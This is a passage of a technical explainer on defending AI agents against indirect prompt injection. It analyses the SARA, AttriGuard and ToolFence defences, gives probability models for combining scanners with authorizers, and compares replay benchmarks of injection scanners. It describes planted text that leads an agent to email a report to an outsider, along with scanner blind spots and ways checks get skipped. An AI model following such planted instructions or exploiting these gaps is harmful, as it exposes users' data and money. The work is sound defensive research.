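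SARA blocks this with a rule called No-History-Promotion. If an argument matches an anchor in F, the value's later appearance in H can't make it HISTORY_BOUND, and the agent can't use it as a SAFE_DEFAULT. The address stays UNSUPPORTED and the email isn't sent unless the user's request or the contract independently supports the address. In the paper's ablation, removing only this rule let slightly more attacks through.

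No-History-Promotion can also stop legitimate work. A website's message telling the agent to enter a one-time code is ACTIONABLE, so the code becomes an anchor. A strict reading of the rule would leave the code unsupported, because its only source is the message that proposed using it. The login would then go ahead only if the reviewer decided that the user's request to log in was enough to support entering the code. ToolFence's rules on where each value must come from could avoid this ambiguity if its initial plan included entering the code.

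### Tracing the quarterly report

The SARA paper illustrates the problem with the request to send Alice the quarterly report, but does not trace each state. Applying its rules to the run gives the following sequence, assuming the Probe and the reviewer both work correctly.

| Proposed call | State before | SARA's response | Probe's label for the output | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the drive | CLEAN | Runs it without review | STATIC | CLEAN |
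| Read the report | CLEAN | Runs it without review | ACTIONABLE | EXPOSED |
| Look up Alice | EXPOSED | Runs it without review, as DATA_ONLY | STATIC | EXPOSED |
| Email the report to Alice | EXPOSED | Reviews and allows it | STATIC | EXPOSED |
| Email the report to the outside address | EXPOSED | Reviews and refuses it | None | EXPOSED |

The user's request supports the email to Alice because it names her as the recipient. The contact lookup only translates her name into an address, which DATA_ONLY evidence may do. The history, H, supports the attachment because its identifier came from the drive search. The planted line also proposes sending the report, but the identifier was already in H by then, so No-History-Promotion doesn't remove the attachment's support.

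The call fails the goal check because the contract permits an email only to Alice. It also fails the argument check. The outside address appears in H, because H contains the report's full text, but it is also an anchor in F and the user never mentioned it.

### When the Probe misses

Now suppose the Probe labels the report STATIC. The state stays CLEAN, and both emails go out without a full review. SARA never checks them against the contract, which rules out the outside address. The Probe's mistake in reading the text therefore also causes SARA to skip the authorization check. The next section gives the general formula for this dependence.

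The paper reports no detection rate for the Probe. SARA's low attack success rates on two benchmarks suggest that the Probe's misses rarely let attacks succeed, but the attacks tested used four fixed wordings, and none was revised to get past the Probe. The Probe has a narrower task than an LLM detector, but the attacker's text could also manipulate it, and the attacker only needs it to return a wrong STATIC label.

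If Alice's contact entry contains a false address, even a perfect Probe would label it STATIC, because the entry proposes no action. If the agent emails that address, or picks the wrong Alice, SARA won't review the email unless other text has already switched the state to EXPOSED.

AttriGuard, another authorizer, shows how skipping a check can undo its benefit. It replays the agent's step with the influence of outside text reduced. A call that exactly matches the replay runs automatically, while other calls can go to a further check. Ahad and colleagues ran it 240 times on authorized actions and 240 times on matched unauthorized ones. The further check blocked 85% of the unauthorized actions that reached it and 66% of the authorized ones. But 57.5% of the unauthorized actions skipped the check, compared with 29.2% of the authorized ones. Overall, AttriGuard blocked 36.3% of the unauthorized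 actions and 47.1% of the authorized ones, a difference too uncertain to show that it favoured either kind. SARA chooses which calls to review differently, so these figures don't estimate its miss rate, but they show why testing the review alone wouldn't be enough.

Under SARA's rules, the EXPOSED state is permanent, so refusing one tool call doesn't exempt the next from checks. This avoids a related fault in the version of AttriGuard that Ahad and colleagues tested, where an intervention could leave the next batch of tool calls without the usual check. This happened to 18 of 168 privileged calls in their defended runs.

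The CLEAN state also departs from long-standing advice in computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, recommended "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a system should deny access unless it has a reason to permit it. SARA runs calls by default until an alert, and only then requires positive support for a call. The 1975 paper also recommended complete mediation, which *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quotes as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority" and describes as the core of access control today. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* also cites it as a requirement. Every call passes through SARA, but in the CLEAN state SARA doesn't check whether the user authorized it.

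### Reviewing every side-effecting call

The simplest fix is to review every call that has side effects and keep the Probe as a source of evidence. In the run where the Probe misses the planted line, the review would still refuse the extra email because the contract names only Alice.

The Probe would still matter when the contract is less specific. In the auditor example, if the Probe misses the injection, F contains no anchor, so No-History-Promotion does not apply. The address from the mailbox search could then count as HISTORY_BOUND, and the reviewer might allow the email. Reviewing every call therefore protects against misses more when the attack goes beyond what the user asked for than when it supplies a detail the user left open.

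One ablation in the SARA paper removed the Probe and F but still reviewed every side-effecting call against the contract and history. More attacks succeeded than with the full system, which suggests that the Probe's records help the reviewer and that reviewing every such call doesn't make up for their absence. The paper doesn't test the Probe together with a review that always runs, so it doesn't show how much the CLEAN shortcut weakens security.

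A result from ToolFence weakens the case for using the shortcut to save time and money on reviews. Li and colleagues compared the full system with an LLM judge that reviewed every call, using Llama3.3-70B on a benchmark of mixed attacks. The judge used 2.8 model calls per task, and the agent took 3.6 times as long as with no defence. ToolFence used 0.9 model calls per task, and the agent took 1.8 times as long as with no defence, because a program checked each call and sent only the unclear ones to a model. Attacks also succeeded slightly less often against ToolFence, at 5.1% compared with 7.0% for the judge. SARA could use a similar program in the CLEAN state to check recipients, amounts and other concrete values against the contract, and save the full review for calls the program couldn't settle.

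The shortcut probably saves less on realistic tasks. If outside instructions are common and mostly harmless, as the AgentDyn paper argues, many runs will become EXPOSED early, and SARA will review most of their side-effecting calls even with the shortcut.

### Limits the paper states

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* describes SARA as a runtime mechanism without a formal security guarantee, because its judgments can wrongly allow or refuse a call. After a refusal, SARA leaves the agent to find another way to finish the task, and weaker models are worse at this. Recovery also mattered when Ahad and colleagues ran AttriGuard on 14 tasks. With conflicting text present, it blocked 13 unauthorized proposals, and the agent then did what the user had authorized in 12 of those runs. It also blocked nine proposals that the user had authorized, and the agent recovered in none of them.

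The paper's threat model assumes that the user's request, the tool descriptions, SARA's own code and the program that executes calls can be trusted. It therefore excludes malicious tool descriptions and attacks that reach the tools without going through SARA. It also excludes harm from false data alone, and cases where the user tells the agent to follow whatever instructions an outside text contains. In the last case, the user has authorized whatever the text instructs, so the contract no longer provides a limit to enforce.

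## What probability theory predicts about combining the two checks

Some simple probability shows how much security SARA gives up by reviewing calls only after an alert, and how its design compares with other ways of combining a scanner and an authorizer. The calculation needs six rates:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d | The chance that the scanner flags an injected tool output (its detection rate) |
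| F | The share of harmless tasks in which the scanner raises at least one alert |
| a₀, a₁ | The chance that the authorizer allows an injected call without an alert (a₀) and with one (a₁) |
| r₀, r₁ | The chance that the authorizer refuses a harmless call without an alert (r₀) and with one (r₁) |

An injected call is one the agent proposes because of planted text, such as the email to the outside address in the quarterly-report run. A call that the authorizer passes to the user counts as allowed if the user approves it and as refused otherwise.

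F grows with the length of the task. If the scanner wrongly flags a share f of harmless outputs, and a task has n of them, then

F = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A false-positive rate of 1% per output therefore becomes 3.9% per task when there are four outputs, as in the quarterly-report run, and 9.6% when there are ten.

### Four rules for combining them

An authorizer working alone lets through a share a₀ of injected calls and stops a share r₀ of harmless tasks.

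Now suppose either check can stop the call, as when an application drops every flagged output. An injected call gets through only if the scanner misses the planted text and the authorizer then allows the call, which has probability (1 − d)a₀. A harmless task stops if the scanner raises a false alert, or if it raises none and the authorizer refuses the call. The total probability of this is F + (1 − F)r₀.

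In SARA's design, an alert triggers the review. Every injection that the scanner misses gets through, and so does a share a₁ of those it flags, so the total share that gets through is (1 − d) + d·a₁. Harmless tasks face a review only after a false alert, so the share stopped is F·r₁.

If a review always runs and an alert only makes it stricter, the authorizer allows a share a₀ of the injected calls that the detector misses and a share a₁ of those it flags. If the detector flags a share d of injected calls, the authorizer allows (1 − d)a₀ + d·a₁ of them overall. Similarly, it stops (1 − F)r₀ + F·r₁ of harmless tasks, where F is the share of harmless tasks that trigger an alert, and r₀ and r₁ are the shares stopped without and with an alert.

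The example in the table uses invented rates: d = 0.7, ten outputs per task with a 1% false-positive rate on each (which gives F = 9.6%), a₀ = 0.10, a₁ = 0.03, r₀ = 0.02 and r₁ = 0.05.

| Rule | Injected calls let through | Example | Harmless tasks stopped | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorizer alone | a₀ | 10% | r₀ | 2% |
| Either check can stop the call | (1 − d)a₀ | 3.0% | F + (1 − F)r₀ | 11.4% |
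| Alert triggers the review | (1 − d) + d·a₁ | 32.1% | F·r₁ | 0.5% |
| Alert tightens a review that always runs | (1 − d)a₀ + d·a₁ | 5.1% | (1 − F)r₀ + F·r₁ | 2.3% |

Reviewing calls only after an alert is by far the least secure rule here. It lets through three times as many injected calls as the authorizer alone, and nearly all of them come from the 30% of injections that the scanner misses. It would let through fewer than the authorizer alone only if the scanner's detection rate exceeded (1 − a₀)/(1 − a₁), which is about 93% with these numbers.

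In return, the rule stops very few harmless tasks, as long as false alerts are rare. If harmless instructions set off SARA's Probe in half of all harmless tasks, the rule would stop 2.5% of harmless tasks, more than the authorizer stops when it reviews everything.

Tightening a review that always runs seems worthwhile. Compared with using the authorizer alone, the share of injected calls that get through falls by d(a₀ − a₁), or 4.9 percentage points, while the share of harmless tasks that are stopped rises by only F(r₁ − r₀), or 0.3 points. Letting either check stop the call is more secure but stops about five times as many harmless tasks. If the scanner had false positives on 0.1% of outputs instead of 1%, letting either check stop the call would stop only 3.0% of harmless tasks.

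### What the formulas leave out

The formulas assume one injected output and one side-effecting call per task. If an agent proposed the injected call three times and the authorizer's errors were independent, a 10% chance of approval per attempt would become a 27% chance of at least one approval. Several planted texts would give the scanner more chances to raise an alert, though it would probably catch or miss all copies of the same text. The formulas also ignore false alerts on the harmless outputs in an attacked task, which would raise the chance of an alert in the example from 70% to about 73%.

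False alerts may not be independent either, because the same kind of routine text tends to recur within a task. One scanner that Liu tested flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs. The benchmark averages 3.5 outputs per task, so if false alerts were independent, about 70% of tasks would have at least one. Liu counted 59.8%. Differences in task length explain some of the gap.

The shares in the table are of injected calls, which are fewer than attack attempts. If the agent ignores four out of five planted lines, the attack success rate is a fifth of the figure in the table.

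### Why most alerts are false when attacks are rare

The table counts attacked and harmless tasks separately, but an agent in ordinary use handles many more harmless ones. If 100 of 100,000 tasks contain an injected call, switching from a tightened review to a rule that lets either check stop the call would stop about two more injected calls and about 9,000 more harmless tasks.

Computer security has dealt with this problem for decades. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) examines programs that search a computer system's logs for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is judging a positive test result without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson's introductory example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because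 the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

Axelsson then imagined a small computer site that produces a million log records a day, with two break-ins that leave traces in ten records each, so only 20 of the million records would be signs of an attack. Even if a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only 1 harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. With 1 false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms would be true.

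The same calculation works for injection alerts. Let π be the share of tool outputs that contain an injection. By Bayes' theorem,

P(injected | alert) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose one output in 1,000 is injected, and take the 69.4% detection rate at 1% false positives that Liu measured for Meta's scanner Prompt Guard 2 on AgentDojo. In a million outputs:

- 1,000 are injected, and the scanner flags 694 of them.
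- 999,000 are harmless, and the scanner flags 9,990 of them.
- Of the 10,684 alerts, 694 are true, or about 6.5%.

A higher detection rate would barely increase the share of alerts that are true. Catching every injection at the same false-positive rate would raise that share only to 9.1%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 41%. Axelsson likewise concluded that the false-positive rate matters far more than the detection rate in intrusion detection.

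Still, an alert is very informative, since it raises the probability of an injection from 0.1% to 6.5%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma for network security: acting on every alarm is expensive when attackers are rare, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless.

### How common injections are

The one-in-1,000 figure is an assumption, and the true rate depends on what an agent reads. The best first-hand data cover public web pages.

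In April 2026, Google published a study of Common Crawl, a web archive whose monthly snapshots each contain 2 to 3 billion pages. Google searched the archive for common injection phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and then checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, and many came from research papers and articles about prompt injection. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute count, so the study does not provide a value for π.

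For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched about 1.2 billion Common Crawl pages from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases and validated the matches through a partly manual process. Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections. These appeared on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000 of those searched. At that rate, only about one in 1,800 alerts from the same scanner as before would be true.

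Most of these injections would also give a tool-call authorizer nothing to stop. Khodayari and colleagues added results from two other search services, for a total of 15,387 injections. Many told AI systems to produce garbage, leave the site's content alone or reveal that they were bots. Only 13 were attempts to extract data, and 157 were attempts to get a command executed. Almost half of the injections in Common Crawl were in HTTP headers. These contain technical information sent with a page, and a browsing tool may never pass them to the model.

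The rate could be much higher for a particular agent. A phrase search misses unusual wording, and both studies cover only the web, not private email and shared files, where an attacker can target one person's agent. Common Crawl also omits most social media. Some attackers already target payments. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that the security company Forcepoint found a web page with complete instructions for a PayPal transaction, written for agents that can make payments.

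A developer should therefore try several values of π, and should count injections in the agent's own traffic where possible.

### When an alert should change the decision

Whether a 6.5% chance of an injection justifies interrupting the user depends on what the call could do. Let p be the probability that a proposed call is an injected one, L the loss if it runs, and c the cost of asking the user. Allowing the call costs pL on average. If the user always answers correctly, asking costs c. The authorizer should therefore ask when

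pL > c, or equivalently p > c/L.

Suppose asking costs $1 and the call is as likely to be injected as the output. For a call that could lose $500, the expected loss is $0.50 before the scan and about $32 after an alert, so the alert changes the decision from allowing to asking. For a call that could lose $10, the expected loss rises from 1 cent to 65 cents, so the authorizer should allow it even after an alert.

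The table gives the loss above which asking is worthwhile at other base rates, with the same scanner and the same $1 cost.

| Share of outputs that are injected | Share of alerts that are true | Ask with no scanner if the loss exceeds | Ask after an alert if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 124,000 | 0.06% | $124,000 | $1,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.5% | $1,000 | $15 |
| 1 in 100 | 41% | $100 | $2.40 |
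| 1 in 10 | 89% | $10 | $1.10 |

An alert matters most for calls whose loss falls between the values in the last two columns. The authorizer can allow calls with smaller losses with or without an alert, and it should ask about calls with larger losses even if there is no alert.

The $1 is also a simplification, because some questions annoy users more than others. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), which studies how often agents should interrupt their users, scores each question by how demanding and how justified it is. It can be worthwhile to ask a shopper for a size they haven't stated, but an agent can avoid asking for a price that appears on the product page. Asking whether to email Alice when the user has just requested it is more like asking for the price.

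Two further adjustments raise the threshold. Agents don't follow every injection they read, so a call is less likely to be injected than an earlier tool output is to contain an injection. If the agent acts on one injection in ten, p after an alert falls to about 0.65%, and asking the user is worthwhile only if the potential loss exceeds about $154. It is still worthwhile for the $500 call. Users also approve some calls that they should refuse. If they catch only half of the injected calls, the threshold doubles to about $308.

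A third option, refusing the call outright, costs (1 − p)V on average, where V is what a harmless call is worth to the user. At p = 6.5%, refusing is cheaper than asking a question that costs $1 only if the call is worth less than about $1.07. For most useful calls, a single alert is therefore a much better reason to ask than to refuse.

The threshold c/L depends only on how large c is relative to L. *OverAct* (2026) uses a similar model to explain why agents call tools they don't need. An agent that treats leaving out a necessary call as far worse than making an unnecessary one has a lower threshold for calling tools, so it selects tools of only marginal relevance. This is a reason to let the authorizer set its own threshold instead of relying on the agent's judgment that a call is worth making.

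Minimizing expected cost can conflict with the rule that a clean scan must never widen permissions. If one output in 1,000 is injected, a clean scan lowers the chance that an output is injected to about 0.03%. Minimizing expected cost would then raise the threshold for asking from $1,000 to about $3,200, and the authorizer would stop asking about a $2,000 payment. But the calculation relies on a detection rate measured on static attacks, so it is safer to keep the $1,000 threshold and use alerts only to lower it.

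### When both checks miss the same attack

People often estimate the value of layered defences by multiplying the checks' error rates, as in (1 − d)a₀. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this is valid only if the layers fail independently. In the formula, a₀ has to be the authorizer's error rate on the injections that the scanner missed. Measuring the authorizer on all injections may give a lower rate, because those the scanner misses may also be harder for the authorizer to detect.

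Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two checks. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In the earlier example, the scanner's miss rate p₁ is 30% and the authorizer's miss rate p₂ is 10%. If their misses are uncorrelated, 3.0% of injections get past both checks. This rises to 7.1% if ρ = 0.3.

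Correlated misses also weaken the tightened review. If the authorizer still allows 3% of injected calls after an alert, the total let through rises from 5.1% to 9.2%, compared with 10% for the authorizer alone. Most of the benefit disappears because the scanner mainly catches injections that the authorizer would have refused anyway. Correlated false alarms partly compensate, since both checks stop the same harmless tasks, but in the example this could reduce the share of harmless tasks stopped only from 11.4% to 9.6%.

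Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured such correlations on 560 agent actions that a check should block. Fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% of them, and an LLM judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. Two LLM judges that each missed 10.5% would together have missed 1.1% if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2%. Across all pairs of judges, the median correlation was 0.34 when a referral to a human counted as a catch, so ρ = 0.3 is a plausible value for two LLM-based checks. Using a judge from a different company didn't clearly help.

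Yang could not determine why the judges failed together. Some actions may be hard for any judge to recognize as harmful. Estimates of the share of excess joint failures this explains ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

The results favour pairing an LLM scanner with a rule-based authorizer, but a weak set of rules adds little even if its errors are independent of the scanner's. The rules missed 53% of a set of cloud and infrastructure actions they weren't designed for. Yang's checks all read the text of the proposed action, whereas a scanner and an authorizer usually read different things, which should lower the correlation between their errors. An LLM reviewer that also reads the tool outputs loses some of this advantage, because the same misleading passage can fool both the reviewer and the scanner.

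Checks can miss the same attack even when they read different inputs. For example, a scanner that looks for instructions and ToolFence's program both miss the false address in Alice's contact entry.

An attacker who knows about both checks can look for attacks of this kind. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied the problem in a related setting, where attackers try to make a chat model break its own safety rules. They tested seven safeguards against attacks that took the defences into account. Estimates based on measuring each safeguard separately were too optimistic in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. For harmless requests, the estimated refusal rate for the full set of safeguards was 60%, but the measured rate was 83%. One possible reason for these errors is that some safeguards alter the text that later ones read, as a scanner does when it deletes a passage before the agent sees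 it.

The formulas do give a limit for an attacker who can always get past the scanner but has no special influence on the authorizer. In that case, d = 0. If either check can stop a call, or if an alert tightens a review that always runs, a fraction a₀ of injected calls gets through, the same as with the authorizer alone. If the review runs only after an alert, all injected calls get through.

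## Replay tests: how accurate scanners are on real tool outputs

A developer can measure two of the rates in those formulas without running an agent: the share of injected outputs a scanner flags and the share of harmless tasks it interrupts. In October 2026, Liu measured both for fifteen scanners and two LLM judges by replaying the tool calls of AgentDojo and τ-bench. The outputs come from simulated mailboxes, banks and shops, but they look like what an agent's scanner reads, which is mostly records, lists and confirmations.

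### How the replay works

For each user task, both benchmarks include a correct sequence of tool calls, called the ground truth. Liu ran these calls without an LLM and saved what each tool returned. The environment contained no attack, so any alert on these outputs is false, and nobody has to judge whether a text is an injection. AgentDojo yielded 339 outputs from 97 tasks. τ-bench yielded 1,533 outputs from 675 tasks, more than the 165 tasks in the benchmark's own paper.

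To get injected outputs, Liu put an attack text into every place in AgentDojo where an attacker could write, then ran the same calls again. Liu counted an output as injected if it differed from the output of the same call in the clean run. Liu's first attempt searched outputs for the attack text instead. Because AgentDojo re-wraps long text when it formats an output, the search missed every copy of one multi-line attack and labelled those outputs harmless, so a scanner that caught them would have seemed to raise false alarms.

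τ-bench has no built-in places for attacks, so Liu added instructions from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, to product names, which a marketplace seller could write. Liu used three attack wordings, each in 144 outputs, for a total of 432 injected outputs.

Liu counts a task as blocked after a single false alert, because every output comes from a call in the correct solution. A task with five outputs therefore needs five correct decisions from the scanner.

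Liu used an AI assistant to write the code and draft the paper. Liu has published the scripts, so other researchers can rerun them to check the results.

### Five scanners compared

The table shows five of the fifteen scanners. Prompt Guard 2 is Meta's scanner, shown here in its 86-million-parameter version. Wolf Defender and Horizon-Labs, both from 2026, are designed for untrusted text that reaches agents.

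| Scanner | AgentDojo: harmless outputs flagged | AgentDojo: tasks blocked | AgentDojo: injections caught | τ-bench: harmless outputs flagged | τ-bench: tasks blocked | τ-bench: injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 11.0% | 20.9% | 52.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 66.9% | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 57.9% |
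| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.8% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 100.0% |

Each row combines results from two thresholds. The columns for flagged outputs and blocked tasks use the scanner's default threshold, while the columns for injections caught use a threshold that flags 1% of harmless outputs. At its default threshold, PIGuard catches 73.1% of the AgentDojo injections but also flags 20.0% of the harmless outputs in the same test. At the higher threshold that flags only 1% of harmless outputs, it catches almost none of the injections.

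With differences this large, the choice of scanner can matter more than the rule for combining it with an authorizer. If every alert stops the task, a deployment loses 69.1% of harmless AgentDojo tasks with ProtectAI v2 and none with Horizon-Labs. The results are also evidence against reviewing tool calls only after an alert. In the earlier worked example, that rule was more secure than the authorizer alone only if the scanner caught more than about 93% of injections. At a 1% false-positive rate, no scanner reached that level on AgentDojo. Horizon-Labs came closest, catching 82.2% of injections with the three attack wordings in the table and 87.9% with five others.

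### The harmless password message

One of AgentDojo's banking tasks involves changing a password and paying a bill. After the password change, the tool returns a record whose only field reads "Password updated." PIGuard gave this output the highest possible score, 1.00, so a deployment that drops flagged outputs would fail the task with no attacker involved.

The mistake is surprising because PIGuard's developers designed it to avoid false alarms. Li and Liu (2024) introduced the scanner under its earlier name, InjecGuard (this Liu is not the author of the replay study). They noticed that scanners often react to single words common in attacks, such as "ignore", and measured this with NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences that each contain one to three such words. The first version of Prompt Guard passed only 0.88% of the sentences and ProtectAI v2 passed 56.64%, while PIGuard passed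 87.32%.

Li and Liu gave the model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it mistook for attacks. They then had an LLM write 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens and retrained the model with them. This corrects a bias against particular words, but the problem with "Password updated.", which contains no instruction, may be the format of the record. The training data also included 435 generated injections in 17 formats, such as JSON and configuration files. Before the retraining, adding these injections had reduced the share of NotInject sentences that passed, from 75.22% to 64.31%. They may have taught the model to associate structured records with attacks, though neither paper tests this.

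Some newer safety classifiers do better on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the sentences, while Granite flagged 1.77% of those with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. However, a good NotInject score isn't enough for an agent. PIGuard flagged about 13% of sentences chosen to cause false alarms, but 29.5% of ordinary AgentDojo outputs.

### From flagged outputs to blocked tasks

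The formula 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ assumes that alerts are independent. AgentDojo averages about 3.5 outputs per task. The table compares the formula's predictions with Liu's counts for the two scanners above and the first version of Prompt Guard. All three flag a similar share of outputs. The last column is calculated from Liu's percentages.

| Scanner | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, predicted | Tasks blocked, measured | Alerts per blocked task |
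|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% | 1.5 |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% | 1.7 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% | 2.1 |

Prompt Guard 1 flags the most outputs but blocks the fewest tasks, because its alerts cluster within the same tasks. Similar text often recurs within a task, so a scanner that wrongly flags one record tends to flag several, and the extra alerts don't block any more tasks.

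Differences in task length also make the formula predict too many blocked tasks. If half the tasks had one output and half had six, the average would still be 3.5, but independent alerts at PIGuard's rate would block only 59% of tasks. Because that is close to the measured figure, PIGuard's result alone doesn't prove that its alerts cluster. But all three scanners ran on the same tasks, so task length can't explain why Prompt Guard 1 blocks 15 fewer tasks than ProtectAI v2 while flagging more outputs.

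Clustering reduces the number of blocked tasks but makes the failures more predictable. The scanner always gives the same text the same score, so a user whose work involves updating passwords would be blocked on every attempt, while other users might never see an alert. A developer should count blocked tasks directly and check what kinds of tasks they are.

### What carries over from one benchmark to another

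Liu compared the scanners' rankings across benchmarks using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| False-positive rates, AgentDojo and τ-bench | 0.67 |
| Detection rates, AgentDojo and τ-bench | 0.28 |
| Detection rates, BIPIA and τ-bench | 0.31 |
| Detection rates, BIPIA and AgentDojo | 0.01 |

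Only the correlation between false-positive rates on AgentDojo and τ-bench is statistically significant. A scanner that raises many false alarms on one benchmark will probably raise many on the other, although the rates can change a lot. ProtectAI v2's rate more than doubled from AgentDojo to τ-bench, while PIGuard's fell by more than half. False-positive rates on ordinary prose are poor predictors of the rates on either benchmark. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails.

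Detection rates are much less predictable. A scanner called Prismor caught 72.2% of injections on AgentDojo and 15.2% on τ-bench, while another, Sheltron, caught 20.1% on AgentDojo and 95.2% on τ-bench. PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA, where it caught 95.1%, and thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo.

A scanner chosen for its BIPIA score could therefore be a bad choice for an agent. Mozilla.ai's 2025 comparison of open-source scanners, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, recommended PIGuard based on its results on BIPIA's emails and tables. All the injected items in that test were emails or tables, but the harmless ones were prompts from a different dataset, so a scanner could have scored well by recognizing emails and tables. The post's precision and recall figures also imply that PIGuard flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts, though the post describes it as permissive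 enough for harmless use.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a workshop paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, Fomin (2026) measured how much a classifier benefits from familiar data. Fomin combined 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text and trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations. When the training data included ordinary business emails from the Enron archive, a classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of other harmless Enron emails. When Fomin left the whole archive out of training, this false-positive rate rose to 17.4%.

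### What the scanners had learned from

Liu searched PIGuard's published training data to find out why it does so well on BIPIA, and found 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including complete emails and tables. These inputs did not include the attack texts used in the main test, but those texts came from the same generator as the attacks PIGuard was trained on and appeared in the same kinds of document.

The training data also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, this time as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. Liu could therefore test whether training on an attack's wording helps a scanner detect it in a tool output. On τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of outputs with attacks from its training data and 55.8% of outputs with the other nine attacks, so training on the attacks didn't help.

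By contrast, Liu searched the five public datasets of planted injections in Horizon-Labs's training set and found no attack text from any of the three benchmarks. The search could find only exact copies, so it may have missed paraphrased attacks. Horizon-Labs still led on both agent benchmarks, probably because it had learned from documents and tool responses with instructions planted in them. Wolf Defender's training data isn't public, and its developers report testing it on attacks taken from AgentDojo, so its τ-bench result is more convincing than its AgentDojo result.

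A developer should therefore choose a scanner based more on whether its training text had the same form as the agent's tool outputs than on which attacks that text included.

### Changing the form of the input

If a scanner reacts to the form of a text, a developer can try changing that form before the scan. Liu tested several changes:

- Removing HTML tables, badges and links from software documentation lowered PIGuard's false-positive rate on it from 24.6% to 5.6%.
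- AgentDojo formats its outputs as YAML, which puts a field name before each value. Removing the names and keeping only the values lowered PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate stayed about the same.
- Sheltron accepts a label for where a text came from. Labelling τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" lowered its false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%.

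These changes take almost no effort and could save many tasks at default thresholds, but they don't make an unsuitable scanner good. Without field names, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo injections at a 1% false positive rate. At the same rate, Sheltron caught 20.1% of AgentDojo injections with the more accurate label, compared with 30.3% with the less accurate one.

Removing markup can also remove evidence of an injection. If the agent reads the original page while the scanner reads a stripped copy, an attacker could put instructions in the part that only the agent reads. It is safer to give the agent the same stripped text if the task doesn't need the rest.

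### When false alarms have to be rarer still

Real injections are rare, so even a 1% false-positive rate per output produces mostly false alerts. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested scanners at much lower false-positive rates, using about 24,000 chat requests and application prompts. The table shows how many injections each scanner caught.

| Scanner | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
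|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| InjecGuard (later PIGuard) | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

Jacob and colleagues built PromptShield themselves. They kept its training datasets and attack phrases separate from those in the test, although both used the same four attack strategies. Cutting its false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% made it miss about a third of injections instead of 5%. Prompt Guard caught 12.8% of injections in this test, whereas Meta had reported 71% at a 1% false positive rate in its own tests, which is another sign that results depend on the test data. The study excluded tool calling, so the table doesn't show how these scanners would perform in an agent.

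Liu's AgentDojo sample is too small to measure such low rates precisely. Finding no false alerts in 339 outputs is compatible with a true rate of about 1%, so Horizon-Labs may produce as many false alerts as Prompt Guard 2. The AgentDojo detection test has only 195 distinct harmless outputs, each repeated for the three attack wordings to make 585, so the 1% threshold depends on about two distinct outputs. This is partly why the 95% confidence interval for one LLM judge's detection rate is so wide, from 26.6% to 75.2%.

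Those 195 outputs also don't include the clean versions of the outputs where Liu planted attacks. Liu's totals imply that PIGuard flags about 42% of these clean versions at its default threshold, compared with 20% of the 195. A threshold that gives PIGuard a 1% false-positive rate in this test would therefore probably give a higher rate across all of an agent's outputs.

Choosing the right threshold in advance is also a problem. Liu chose thresholds using the test data, as did Jacob and colleagues, but this isn't possible in deployment. In Fomin's experiments, the best threshold on a scale from 0 to 1 ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. A threshold that suits an agent's email tool may therefore be wrong for its web browser.

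### Telling the scanner what the user asked for

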